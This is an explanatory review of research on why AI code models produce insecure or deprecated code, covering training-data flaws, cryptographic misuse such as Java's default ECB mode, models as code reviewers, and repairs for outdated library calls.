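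CodeQL reported 248 problems in ChatGPT's code, 18% fewer than the 302 in the forum's code (the paper rounds this to 20%). Some were quality problems rather than security problems, such as code that can never run. In both sets, the most common types were weak cryptography, files and connections left open, and hard-coded passwords or keys.

The individual flaws matched less well. Counting each kind of problem once per snippet, Hamer and colleagues found 158 in ChatGPT's code and 183 in the forum's. About 67 appeared in both ChatGPT's code and the matching forum answer, which is 25% of the 274 distinct problems and roughly 42% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT hard-coded credentials in 36 places, compared with 20 in the forum's code, but never mishandled the seed of a random number generator, a mistake that appeared 16 times on the forum.

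ChatGPT's 40% overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people who answer the same question independently make the same mistake. If they also share 40% of their flaws, the overlap isn't evidence of copying. A low overlap wouldn't rule out copying, because the model could have learned the flaw from another answer or a tutorial. People also often include their own code when they ask a question, so ChatGPT may have taken some of the flaws from the prompt.

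### Training on cleaned code

Improta and colleagues varied the training data and compared the resulting models, which the other approaches do not do. They fine-tuned (trained slightly further) two copies of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model. One copy learned from all 4.41 million Python functions in their collection, and the other from the 4.16 million left after they removed every function that Semgrep had flagged or that contained a syntax error. The original model and both copies then each wrote 551,641 functions from the same descriptions. The researchers also ran all three models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests.

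| Model | Functions flagged | All alerts | Security alerts | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.09% | 62,715 | about 5,150 | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on all the code | 5.85% | 73,251 | about 5,030 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on cleaned code | 2.16% | 22,466 | about 2,760 | 50% |

The security counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. Cleaning the data reduced all alerts by 69% and security alerts by 45%, with almost no loss of working code. The two fine-tuned copies differed only in their data, so the reductions are good evidence that flawed training code causes some of the flaws in the output.

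It is less clear how many of the flaws the training data causes. The researchers used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to grade the results, so the second copy may have learned only to avoid the patterns in Semgrep's rules. They checked 400 alerts by hand and found that almost 98% were correct, but that check could not reveal flaws that Semgrep had missed. Firouzi and Ghafari's results suggest that it missed many. Both copies also started from DeepSeek-Coder, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens of code and text that nobody had cleaned in this way. That earlier training may have caused many of the remaining 2,760 security alerts.

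After fine-tuning on all the code, the model often referred to a function without the parentheses needed to call it, or wrote a condition whose two branches did the same thing. Both mistakes were much rarer in the training functions, so the model did not simply reproduce the proportions in its data.

Other interventions support the same conclusion. Cotroneo and colleagues, whose work Improta and colleagues discuss, deliberately added vulnerable examples to small fine-tuning sets of fewer than 700 functions. The more they added, the more vulnerable code the models wrote. One of the better-controlled experiments in He and colleagues' review kept the model design, the amount of training text and the other data fixed, and found that removing code that would not compile led to more correct programs, but it did not measure security. The causal link between training data and flaws is therefore well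 supported for small models and for flaws that a tool can detect, but there is no comparable experiment on a frontier model trained from scratch.

### Secure training and its cost

Developers can also leave the original training data alone and teach the model secure habits afterwards. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, used 803 pairs of programs that did the same job, one securely and one with a vulnerability. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer the secure programs and another to prefer the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of each copy gave two directions of change, τ_sec and τ_insec. They then combined them:

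W = W_base + τ_sec − 1.5 τ_insec

The new model moves towards the secure copy and away from the vulnerable one, and it runs at about the same speed as the original.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones, including SVEN, which steers the model with a short, trained hidden prefix and leaves its weights unchanged. They ran 100 attempts at each of 17 tasks, using unit tests to check whether each program worked and CodeQL to check it for the weakness likely to arise in that task. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of programs that worked and the second is the share that both worked and were secure.

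| Model | Original | SVEN | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81% / 60% | 75% / 64% | 97% / 96% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 83% / 58% | 68% / 49% | 81% / 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 88% / 66% | 92% / 76% | 84% / 68% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 89% / 61% | 84% / 69% | 89% / 75% |

With SVEN, the share of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's valid programs that passed the security check rose from 69% to 81%, but the model wrote fewer programs that were both working and secure. Measuring security alone would have missed this drop. The task vectors reduced the amount of working code only slightly at the chosen strength, although stronger settings began to break programs.

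The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the strength of 1.5 after comparing results on the same 17 tasks. But the method also improved results by 2 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, on 12 tasks whose weaknesses did not appear in the 803 pairs. The models are unlikely to have learned so much about other weaknesses from so few examples, so they had probably learned many of the secure patterns before the retraining. The experiment does not show why the models tended to write insecure code, because retraining can correct that tendency whatever its cause.

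### Other causes of insecure output

The code surrounding the gap a model is filling can affect whether its output is flawed more than anything specific in the training data does. Pearce and colleagues found this with Copilot, and Sun and colleagues found it with current agents.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases*, reached a different conclusion. They took 200 short functions from Big-Vul and showed six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the vulnerable and the patched version of each as an example for new code. The baseline rate of vulnerable output was 45%, and the vulnerable examples raised it by 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. The models wrote the flaws about as often after seeing the patched version.

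Some of the paper's other numbers suggest a larger effect. For the average model, 48 flaws appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31 only after the patched one. A net difference of 17 in 200 would be about 8 percentage points, more than the reported range. The significance test also treated the two sets of results as independent, although they came from the same functions, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

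Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools, has claimed the opposite, that Copilot repeats vulnerabilities already present in a user's project. Both findings could be correct. In the experiments by Pearce's and Sun's teams, the nearby code did much the same job as the code the model had to write, so the model could reuse the pattern directly. A vulnerable function in Big-Vul may differ from its patched version by a single check, which leaves the two prompts almost identical. Snyk's claim therefore fits the evidence for projects that already contain an insecure way of doing the model's current task, but an insecure example does not necessarily affect everything the model writes next.

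Training that rewards code only for passing tests could also contribute, since ordinary tests seldom detect insecure code. It might also encourage insecure code if extra checks make a program more likely to fail a test. Cannavale and colleagues found that some new models make memory errors that their predecessors avoided. This is consistent with an effect of such training, but the training data also changed between generations. None of the studies above compares the same model before and after such training.

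Fine-tuning can make a model's code worse even when the new training data contains no code. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on online comments. The rate of flagged flaws rose by 16% after training on ordinary comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones, although the models had no new insecure examples to copy and solved at least as many problems as before. The problems came from HumanEval, which seldom involves security, and one of the two checkers looks mainly for general coding mistakes, so many of the flaws may have been harmless.

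Finally, a library can make the unsafe choice the easiest one to write. Here are two ways to fetch a web page with the Python library `requests`:

```python
requests.get(url)
requests.get(url, timeout=10)
```

A request to a server can wait forever for an answer if the programmer doesn't set a time limit and the library has no default. Missing time limits were among the most common problems that Improta and colleagues found in their training functions, along with files opened without specifying a text encoding. A model that leaves out the time limit is following common practice, but the library's designers share the blame. If they added a default limit, the same code would be safe without retraining the model.

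Cleaning the training data can partly make up for an unsafe default. When Improta and colleagues fine-tuned on cleaned code, alerts in the category that includes omitting the safer option fell from about 18,400 to 4,600. The cleaning worked because Semgrep has rules that flag this omission.

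## Outdated cryptography

Java's standard encryption library has a more dangerous default than a missing time limit. A programmer who wants to encrypt data first asks the library for a cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard):

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES")
Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding")
Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")
```

The first two lines do the same thing, because Java defaults to ECB mode when the programmer names only the algorithm. ECB leaks information about the message. The third line selects GCM, a modern mode that avoids the leak. Nobody has found a practical attack on AES itself, so the danger comes entirely from the mode.

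### How ECB leaks

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and a mode is a rule for applying it to longer messages. ECB (Electronic Codebook) encrypts every block Pᵢ separately with the same key K:

Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ)

Equal plaintext blocks therefore give equal ciphertext blocks. Suppose a clinic encrypts a file of four test results, each padded to 16 characters. In the table, each letter stands for 16 bytes of ciphertext.

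| Patient | Plaintext block | ECB | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TEST: NEGATIVE | A | P |
| 2 | TEST: NEGATIVE | A | Q |
| 3 | TEST: POSITIVE | B | R |
| 4 | TEST: NEGATIVE | A | S |

A thief without the key can still see that patient 3's result differs from the others. If the thief knows that patient 1 tested negative, they can work out the other three results. An attacker who can change the file could copy block 1 over block 3, and the clinic would then decrypt four negative results.

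An older alternative, CBC (Cipher Block Chaining), combines each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it: Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), where ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The first block has no previous block, so the program supplies a random one, called the initialisation vector. If the program always uses the same vector, identical messages again produce identical ciphertexts. GCM also detects tampering, but it needs a *nonce*, a value that must never repeat under the same key. Reusing a nonce can reveal how two messages differ and let an attacker forge new ones.

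### Why fast hashes are unfit for passwords

A website should store a hash of each password, which is a fixed-length value that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, is broken because anyone can construct two inputs with the same hash. This flaw rules it out for digital signatures but matters little for passwords. MD5 is unsuitable for passwords because it is fast, so an attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses quickly. Plain SHA-256 has the same problem, even though nobody has broken it.

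There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. At 10 billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can manage for SHA-256, an attacker who has stolen the hashes can try them all in 21 seconds. If the site repeats the hash 600,000 times for each password, the same search takes about 145 days. Like ECB, plain hashing gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so two users with the same password get the same hash. Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each password prevents this and makes the attacker search separately for each user.

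Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* that MD5 may be acceptable for detecting accidental damage to a file. A reviewer therefore can't judge a call to MD5 without knowing what the program uses it for.

### Misuse in public code

The best-known figure on cryptographic misuse comes from 2013, when Egele and colleagues built a tool to check Android apps against six rules, one of which forbids ECB mode. They ran it on 11,748 apps that used cryptography, and 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

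Some of that code probably came from forums. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues collected security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, classified them as secure or insecure, and searched 1.3 million Android apps for copies. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. A match doesn't prove copying, but the results show how widely the same insecure code had spread.

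In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) examined the kind of source code that models train on. They searched GitHub for Java projects that used either of two popular cryptographic libraries and had readable comments. They manually recorded the sequence of library calls used for each security task, which gave 213 sequences from 42 projects. They found rules for correct use for 206 of these sequences, and 123 of the 206 (59.7%) broke at least one rule.

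Not all of these misuses are dangerous. One of the more common, converting text to bytes without naming an encoding, can make an integrity check fail, but Tony and colleagues don't consider it a serious security risk. Insecure defaults, mostly AES without a mode, were about as common. Tony and colleagues may have undercounted these, because they treat `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` as safe if the program has first registered Bouncy Castle, a third-party library that they say runs AES in CBC mode. Bouncy Castle's default for AES is also ECB, and Java would normally use its own version first anyway, because a newly registered library normally goes to the end of Java's list.

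The same mistakes appear in much newer projects. Yan and colleagues scanned 9,403 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a recent standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Of the 720 servers with cryptographic code, 19.7% misused it. One used ECB with DES, a cipher from the 1970s whose keys are short enough to guess, and another based its login tokens on MD5. This rate is far lower than the earlier ones, but the studies used different rules and tools, so the difference doesn't show that programmers have improved.

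### What models write

In the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, OpenAI asked Codex models of several sizes to create RSA keys, which are used for public-key encryption, and to set up AES. It counted an RSA key as clearly insecure if it was shorter than 2,048 bits, and an AES setup if it used ECB mode. The models often produced these insecure configurations, and larger models were not reliably better. The test covered only the most obvious mistakes, so a program could pass with a key written into its source code.

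Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) searched more widely in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. In September 2023, they gave 48 Java tasks to GPT-4 without mentioning secure coding, and collected 30 answers to each. They discarded programs that didn't compile or used the wrong interface, then checked the rest by hand, with help where it applied from CryptoGuard, a static analyzer for cryptographic code. The program counts below are sums of their results for individual tasks.

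| Java interface | Used for | Programs checked | Share with misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java Cryptography Architecture | encryption, hashing, keys | 732 | 62% |
| Java Secure Socket Extension | secure connections | 148 | 85% |
| Google OAuth | access through a Google account | 47 | 100% |
| Android Biometrics | fingerprint login | 9 | 100% |

The connection failures are more serious than the fingerprint failures in the last row. Every program that was supposed to validate a server's certificate failed to do so properly, typically by accepting any certificate, which lets an attacker impersonate the server. All nine programs in the last row omitted an extra step that Google recommends, in which the fingerprint unlocks an encryption key. That omission mainly helps an attacker who already controls the phone's operating system.

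Of the 89 programs written for the three tasks on ordinary symmetric encryption, 86 used ECB. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this partly to ECB's popularity in public code and partly to Java's default, but they don't report how many programs specified ECB and how many specified no mode. A safer default would have fixed only the latter.

When the task specified CBC, a better mode, the programs had other flaws. Of the 86, 71 used a predictable initialisation vector, 77 used a hard-coded or otherwise predictable key, and only eight had neither flaw. GPT-4 did much better at generating secure random numbers, with misuse in about 3% of programs, so it had learned some parts of the library well.

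Mousavi and colleagues note that GPT-4's 62% misuse rate is close to the 64% that an earlier study found for the same interface in Java projects on GitHub. Similar rates are to be expected if GPT-4 copies public code, but the match is weak evidence of copying because the GitHub figure is a share of individual uses and the GPT-4 figure is a share of whole programs. A different mix of tasks would also have changed the GPT-4 figure considerably.

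Newer models still write flawed cryptographic code. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python tasks, each in three versions. One version encouraged an unsafe shortcut, one gave no security advice, and one spelled out good practice. A model judge, GPT-4o, checked each program against a list of 58 kinds of flaw. Across all three versions, it found at least one flaw in 70% of GPT-5.1's programs and 89% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, had the lowest rate, at 56%.

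The small model probably doesn't know the most about cryptography. A longer program has more places for a flaw, and the study reports only flaws, not whether the programs worked. The comparison between prompts is more informative. Across all seven models, spelling out good practice reduced the share of flawed programs only from 74.2% to 71.7%. Manolov and colleagues found that models often avoided the specific mistake they were warned about but made others.

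Veracode, which found that models pass about 87% of its cryptography tasks, looks for broken or outdated algorithms. *CIPHER* also counts badly handled keys, missing tamper protection and many other mistakes, which could explain why these rates seem to contradict Veracode's. Models may have mostly learned which algorithms to avoid but not how to use the secure ones. The Java study fits this explanation, since none of its ten types of cryptographic misuse was choosing an old cipher such as DES.

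### Rust, where most of the code did not compile

Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, tested Rust, a language with fewer examples for models to learn from. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for programs using two modern ciphers, AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder combined, 38 of 80 AES programs compiled, but none of the 80 ChaCha20 programs did. For Gemini, 3 of 40 AES programs and 15 of 40 ChaCha20 programs compiled. The models always output the most likely next token, so the ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt were probably very similar, which makes the effective sample smaller than 240.

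The study's own analyzer flagged 32 of the 56 working programs (57%). All 32 called `unwrap()`, which stops the program if decryption fails. This medium-severity problem could let an attacker crash a server with a malformed message, but it doesn't expose any secrets. Only two programs had critical flaws. One had a hard-coded key, and the other reused a nonce. None used a weak random number generator or a deprecated interface.

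Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41% of the compilation failures to invented functions, and give `generate_nonce()` as an example. But that function exists. One of their prompts tells the models to call it, and a program that compiled does call it. The Rust compiler reports a function as missing if the program hasn't imported the component that provides it, so some of the functions they counted as invented may have been real functions with a missing import.

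This also weakens one of the study's conclusions. When models first had to explain how to generate nonces safely, they produced 4 working programs out of 60, compared with 21 for a plain request. The study argues that explaining the principle led models to invent functions that matched it. Forgetting an import is a much smaller mistake, and a coding agent that can read the compiler's error message could often correct it.

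### Models as reviewers of cryptographic code

*Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) compared GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with static analyzers on two sets of Java programs. The first, CryptoAPI-Bench, has 144 misuses and 37 sound cases. The second, part of the OWASP Benchmark, has 477 misuses and 498 sound cases. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Reviewer | CryptoAPI-Bench: miss rate | CryptoAPI-Bench: false alarm rate | OWASP: miss rate | OWASP: false alarm rate |
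|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CryptoGuard | 17% | 51% | 8% | 5% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 22% | 76% | 46% | 40% |
| Snyk Code | 35% | 81% | 0% | 100% |

Masood and Vargas Martin conclude that GPT-4o-mini beat the static tools on CryptoAPI-Bench. They base this on the F-score, which combines the share of misuses found with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 87.6% and CryptoGuard 84.8%. But a reviewer that flagged all 181 cases without reading them would score 88.6%, because most are misuses. GPT-4o-mini flagged all but three cases, and those three were also misuses.

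Masood and Vargas Martin report that the model tended to suggest good practices and then label the code as misuse, even when nothing was wrong. They argue that finding every misuse matters more than avoiding false alarms, but that does not justify a reviewer that flags every sound program.

GPT-4o-mini's explanations were better than its verdicts. CryptoGuard misses DES if the programmer writes its name in lower case, but GPT-4o-mini recognised DES even when the code built the name by replacing the first letter of "AES" with a D. In a set of similarly disguised examples, it flagged all 29 misuses but also the only secure example. *Beyond Rules*, by Masood and Vargas Martin, later added Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 to the comparison, and GPT-4o-mini still did best on the disguised misuses.

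More specific instructions can help. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, tested five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and found that more than half of the 11,940 reports examined could be false alarms. The researchers then gave the models descriptions of six categories of misuse and had them check their findings against the code. With both changes, the best setup detected nearly 90% of the misuses. This approach also led to 63 reports of misuse in open-source projects, and the developers had acknowledged 46 of them.

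The researchers also corrected the benchmarks. They replaced test program names that revealed the answer, such as `LessThan1000IterationPBE`, with neutral ones. They removed cases with doubtful labels, including a program labeled as a misuse because it printed an ordinary random number.

*CIPHER* more recently tested its judge, GPT-4o, against experts on 210 programs. GPT-4o had to choose from the list of 58 flaws and quote the offending lines, and its verdict was the majority vote over several runs. It found 85% of the flaws, and 87% of its flags were right. Its agreement with the experts was far better than chance, so it was not simply flagging everything. But the 210 programs are only about 1% of those the seven models wrote, and Manolov and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may share blind spots with the other OpenAI models it judged.

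General-purpose static analysis did worse on the Rust programs. CodeQL missed both critical flaws and raised two alerts, both false, because a program filled a nonce with zeros before overwriting it with random bytes.

### Do models condemn the ECB code they write?

GPT-4 sometimes wrote code that used MD5 but recommended SHA-256 in the accompanying explanation, so it had learned that MD5 was a poor choice and used it anyway. The evidence that models recognize ECB as insecure is less direct. GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every misuse in CryptoAPI-Bench, which includes ECB, but it also flagged every program without a misuse, so its results don't show that it can tell ECB from a safe mode.

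A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would give GPT-4 its own 86 ECB programs, mixed with copies that use GCM correctly, and count how many of each it flags. The model would probably recognise ECB, MD5 or DES when the code names them, because many textbooks, forum answers and static analyzer rules warn against them by name.

`Cipher.getInstance("AES")` is harder to catch because it uses ECB without naming it. A reviewer has to know that Java defaults to ECB to see that the warnings apply, and much of the public code containing this line presents it as normal. Cryptography is also a small part of the code that models learn from. Tony and colleagues found that only about 2% of 10,000 call sequences in a general Java test set used either of the two cryptographic libraries they studied.

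Sometimes the written advice is out of date. Repeating a password hash 1,000 times was once a common recommendation, and Mousavi and colleagues still used it as their minimum. The rules that Tony and colleagues followed require 10,000 repetitions, and by 2023 the security organisation OWASP recommended 600,000 for one widely used method. Xia and colleagues found that CryptoAPI-Bench counted a program with 1,020 repetitions as secure. A reviewing model that learned the old number from real security advice could approve such a program.

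Other flaws exist only in a combination of functions, so there may be no warning to match. In an example from Yan and colleagues, one function makes a key by cutting a password to length, and another encrypts data with AES in CBC mode. Each function looks reasonable by itself. But when a user asks a language model that has both as tools to encrypt a file with a password, the model may combine them and encrypt the file with a key that is easy to guess. A reviewer who checks the functions one at a time would miss this.

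## Deprecated library functions

Recommendations for password hashing rose gradually over many years. A library can make good code obsolete much faster. PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has had three names for the function that solves least-squares problems, where the task is to find the x that brings Ax as close as possible to b:

```python
torch.gels(b, A)           # deprecated in version 1.2, August 2019
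torch.lstsq(b, A)          # deprecated in version 1.9, June 2021
torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b)   # the current form
```

A programmer who wrote the second line in 2020 was following PyTorch's advice. A year later the line was out of date, and current versions of PyTorch stop with an error when they reach it. Many copies remain in public repositories.

Correcting only the name would not fix the call, because the newest function takes its arguments in the opposite order. If A has 100 rows and three columns, and b is a single column of 100 numbers, `torch.linalg.lstsq(b, A)` runs without an error but solves a different problem.

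Forum answers also become outdated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4% of obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted. Users had updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers. Training only on recent answers would not remove the problem, because people still post outdated methods.

### How often models write deprecated calls

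Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, made the first measurement. They read the documentation and change logs of eight popular Python libraries from 2019 onwards and listed 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement. They then searched open-source projects and found 9,022 pieces of code that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the line with the call and gave the resulting 28,125 prompts to seven models, which wrote the next line.

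A model could also call something else entirely. If N is the number of prompts, D the number of completions that call the deprecated function and R the number that call its replacement, the two measures are:

plausible use = (D + R) / N

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

| Model | Plausible use | Deprecated usage rate, outdated code | Deprecated usage rate, current code | Deprecated usage rate, all |
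|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Plausible use is low because most unfinished functions can continue in many reasonable ways. The deprecated usage rate excludes continuations that use neither function of the pair. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-3.5's 37.4% as a share of all the model's predicted library calls, but the figure is a share of the 13.2% of completions that used either function. GPT-3.5 therefore wrote the deprecated function in about 5% of its completions.

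The overall rate also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. These are CodeLlama's results as counts, worked out from the published percentages:

| Surrounding code | Prompts | Plausible completions | Deprecated calls | Deprecated usage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 9,022 | 1,949 | 1,693 | 86.9% |
| Current | 19,103 | 4,642 | 562 | 12.1% |
| All | 28,125 | 6,591 | 2,255 | 34.2% |

Three-quarters of CodeLlama's deprecated calls came from the third of the prompts that were outdated. Its rate of deprecated calls would have been about 47% if half the prompts had been outdated, and about 19% if a tenth had been. The overall rate of 34.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what a programmer would see. Someone starting a new project would see a rate closer to the 12.1%, and someone maintaining an old one would see a rate closer to the 86.9%.

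Even the 86.9% may overstate the error rate. The prompts did not give the library version, and some of the outdated projects may have used one in which the deprecated function was still the right choice.

### Why the old call comes out

Wang and colleagues also measured the probability that six of the models assigned to each function. For every prompt, they summed the log probabilities of the tokens in the deprecated name, then did the same for the replacement. The deprecated name was significantly more likely in outdated code, and the replacement was significantly more likely in current code. Name length cannot explain this reversal, although summing log probabilities does favour shorter names, and `torch.lstsq` is shorter than `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

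The code surrounding outdated and current calls also differs. For the same pair of functions, the variable and function names in the outdated and current code overlapped by only 27% on average. An older project tends to use other old functions too, and the model continues in the same style. Pearce's and Sun's teams found the same dependence on nearby code with security flaws.

The researchers attribute the deprecated calls to training data that contains them and to the models' lack of knowledge of the deprecation when they generate code. The first cause is very likely, since the training collections hold many superseded versions of files. The likelihood test does not establish the second, because a model could have learned that `torch.lstsq` was deprecated and still assigned it the highest probability. Nobody asked the models whether the function was deprecated.

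Models' rates of deprecated function use were mostly around 20% or lower on NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow, but 50% to 70% on PyTorch and 40% to 100% on Transformers, a library for language models. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how closely the new usage resembles the old. When a library only moves a function to another package, the surrounding code gives the model few clues about which name to use. Transformers had by far the most similar old and new code, and the highest rates. Seaborn, a plotting library, fits this explanation less well, because its old and new code were the least similar of all eight libraries, yet its rates ran from 20% to 60%.

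The mix of prompts probably also contributes. Outdated code supplied 61% of the prompts for Transformers and 42% for PyTorch, but only 16% for NumPy. The mix cannot be the whole explanation either, because 45% of scikit-learn's prompts came from outdated code, yet its rates of deprecated function use were low.

### Repairing the output or the model

The same study tested two repairs, both using the list of 145 pairs. The first, REPLACEAPI, checks each completion against the list. If it finds a deprecated function, it deletes the name and everything after it, inserts the replacement and lets the model finish the line. The second, INSERTPROMPT, adds a comment with an instruction to use the replacement instead of the deprecated function, and then has the model write the line again.

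REPLACEAPI led the six open models to call the replacement in 85% to nearly 100% of cases. It does not work with GPT-3.5, because users cannot intervene in the middle of that model's output. INSERTPROMPT's success rate ranged from 26% for the smallest CodeGen model to 97% for GPT-3.5. Fewer of the repaired lines matched what the programmer had written, at 31% to 48% with REPLACEAPI and 21% for GPT-3.5 with INSERTPROMPT. In one failure, the repair correctly inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, but CodeGen 2B extended the name to `tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def()`, a function that does not exist.

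The researchers tested both repairs only in current code, where the original line served as the correct answer. The repairs may do worse in outdated code, where models use deprecated functions most often.

Lin and colleagues point out that REPLACEAPI delays completions because it must check each one before showing it and sometimes run the model twice. They instead tried *model editing*, which adjusts a model's weights to change one piece of knowledge. They compared ten editing methods on three small models and developed an improved one, AdaLoRA-L, which changes only the layers that matter most for the function in question.

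After an edit with AdaLoRA-L, the models called the replacement at least 98% of the time in the code used for the edit. In different code that needed the same function, they did so 74% to 84% of the time, compared with about 97% for the simple substitution, REPLACEAPI, which also reproduced the whole line slightly more often. The paper's conclusion that editing is more effective therefore applies only to the code used for the edit and reworded versions of it.

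Editing can also damage the model. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, used AdaLoRA-L to edit three small models and then tested them on the short Python problems of HumanEval. The share of problems solved fell from 52% to 4% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and from 57% to 0% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. The researchers suggest that repeatedly editing a model to use set replacements changes far more than how it handles the functions concerned.

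Their alternative is *unlearning*, which makes the deprecated call less likely without prescribing a replacement. The best of eight methods, gradient difference, trains the model away from its deprecated completions and towards other completions it had produced for the same code. The researchers tested it on code where the original model had written the deprecated function at least once in five attempts. In examples not used for training, the share of completions with that function fell from 28–34% to 2–5%, and HumanEval scores changed by less than one percentage point.

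The models did not always switch from the deprecated function to its replacement. The replacement's share rose from 20% to 36% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but only from 14% to 15% for StarCoder2 and from 17% to 20% for DeepSeek-Coder. In most other cases the models used neither function, and the study did not check whether those lines worked.

Functions deprecated after a model's knowledge cutoff were considerably harder to unlearn than those deprecated before it, plausibly because the training data contained years of ordinary use of the later group and no deprecation notices, so the model saw few alternatives to the old calls.

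### Newer models, documentation and error messages

The models in these studies are small or old. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger ones on 328 Python problems from 26 libraries. Each prompt names a library version, and hidden tests run the answer with that version, so the older function is sometimes the correct answer. The researchers chose versions that most of the models would have seen in training, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can apply what it has learned about one version without confusing it with another.

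The largest models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had to draw a plot with seaborn 0.13.0. It set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version had deprecated `bw` in favour of two new parameters. The study by Wang and colleagues would not have counted this mistake, because the function itself was current.

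Supplying documentation helped less than one might expect. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and the best result was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. Error messages helped more. Letting models retry after seeing the error from a failed visible test raised GPT-4.1 to 63.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 44.2% to 70.4%. However, those tests were written for the specific library change, and a real project may have no test that covers it.

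Error messages also don't help while the deprecated function still works. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models on tasks where both the old and the new function would run. On the tasks that involved moving code to another version, the method with the best strict score succeeded 80.49% of the time if deprecated calls counted as correct and 50.00% if they did not. Ordinary tests would have accepted the deprecated calls, and the project would have broken only when the library removed the functions.

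Even when given documentation, a model may rely on what it learned in training instead. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. Forty-five were deprecations, 128 altered an existing function and 97 added a new one. The researchers gave the changes to 11 models whose training data ended in 2023 and asked for a short program that used each change correctly. They measured how often the programs used the change at least in part, and how often those programs ran.

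| Information in the prompt | Programs that used the change | Share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|
| One description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

The abstract gives 42.6% as a share of all programs, but the calculation excludes programs that ignored the change. Multiplying the two columns suggests that about 32% of all programs succeeded with the description alone and about 62% with documentation.

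The models handled deprecations more easily than the other changes. With documentation, they switched to the recommended function 95% of the time, partly because many of the replacements were old enough for the models to have learned them. Altered functions were harder because the name stayed the same and only a parameter had changed. Of the programs that still ignored a change under the best prompts, 42% left it out altogether and 16% used the old function.

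Some of these failures are harmless. In one example, GPT-4o mini was told to use NumPy's new `unique_values` function, but it called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. `np.unique` is not deprecated and gives the right answer.

In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) gave models relevant parts of the installed library's source code, which always matches the version in use. They report better results than with retrieved documentation on 316 tasks run under older and newer library versions.

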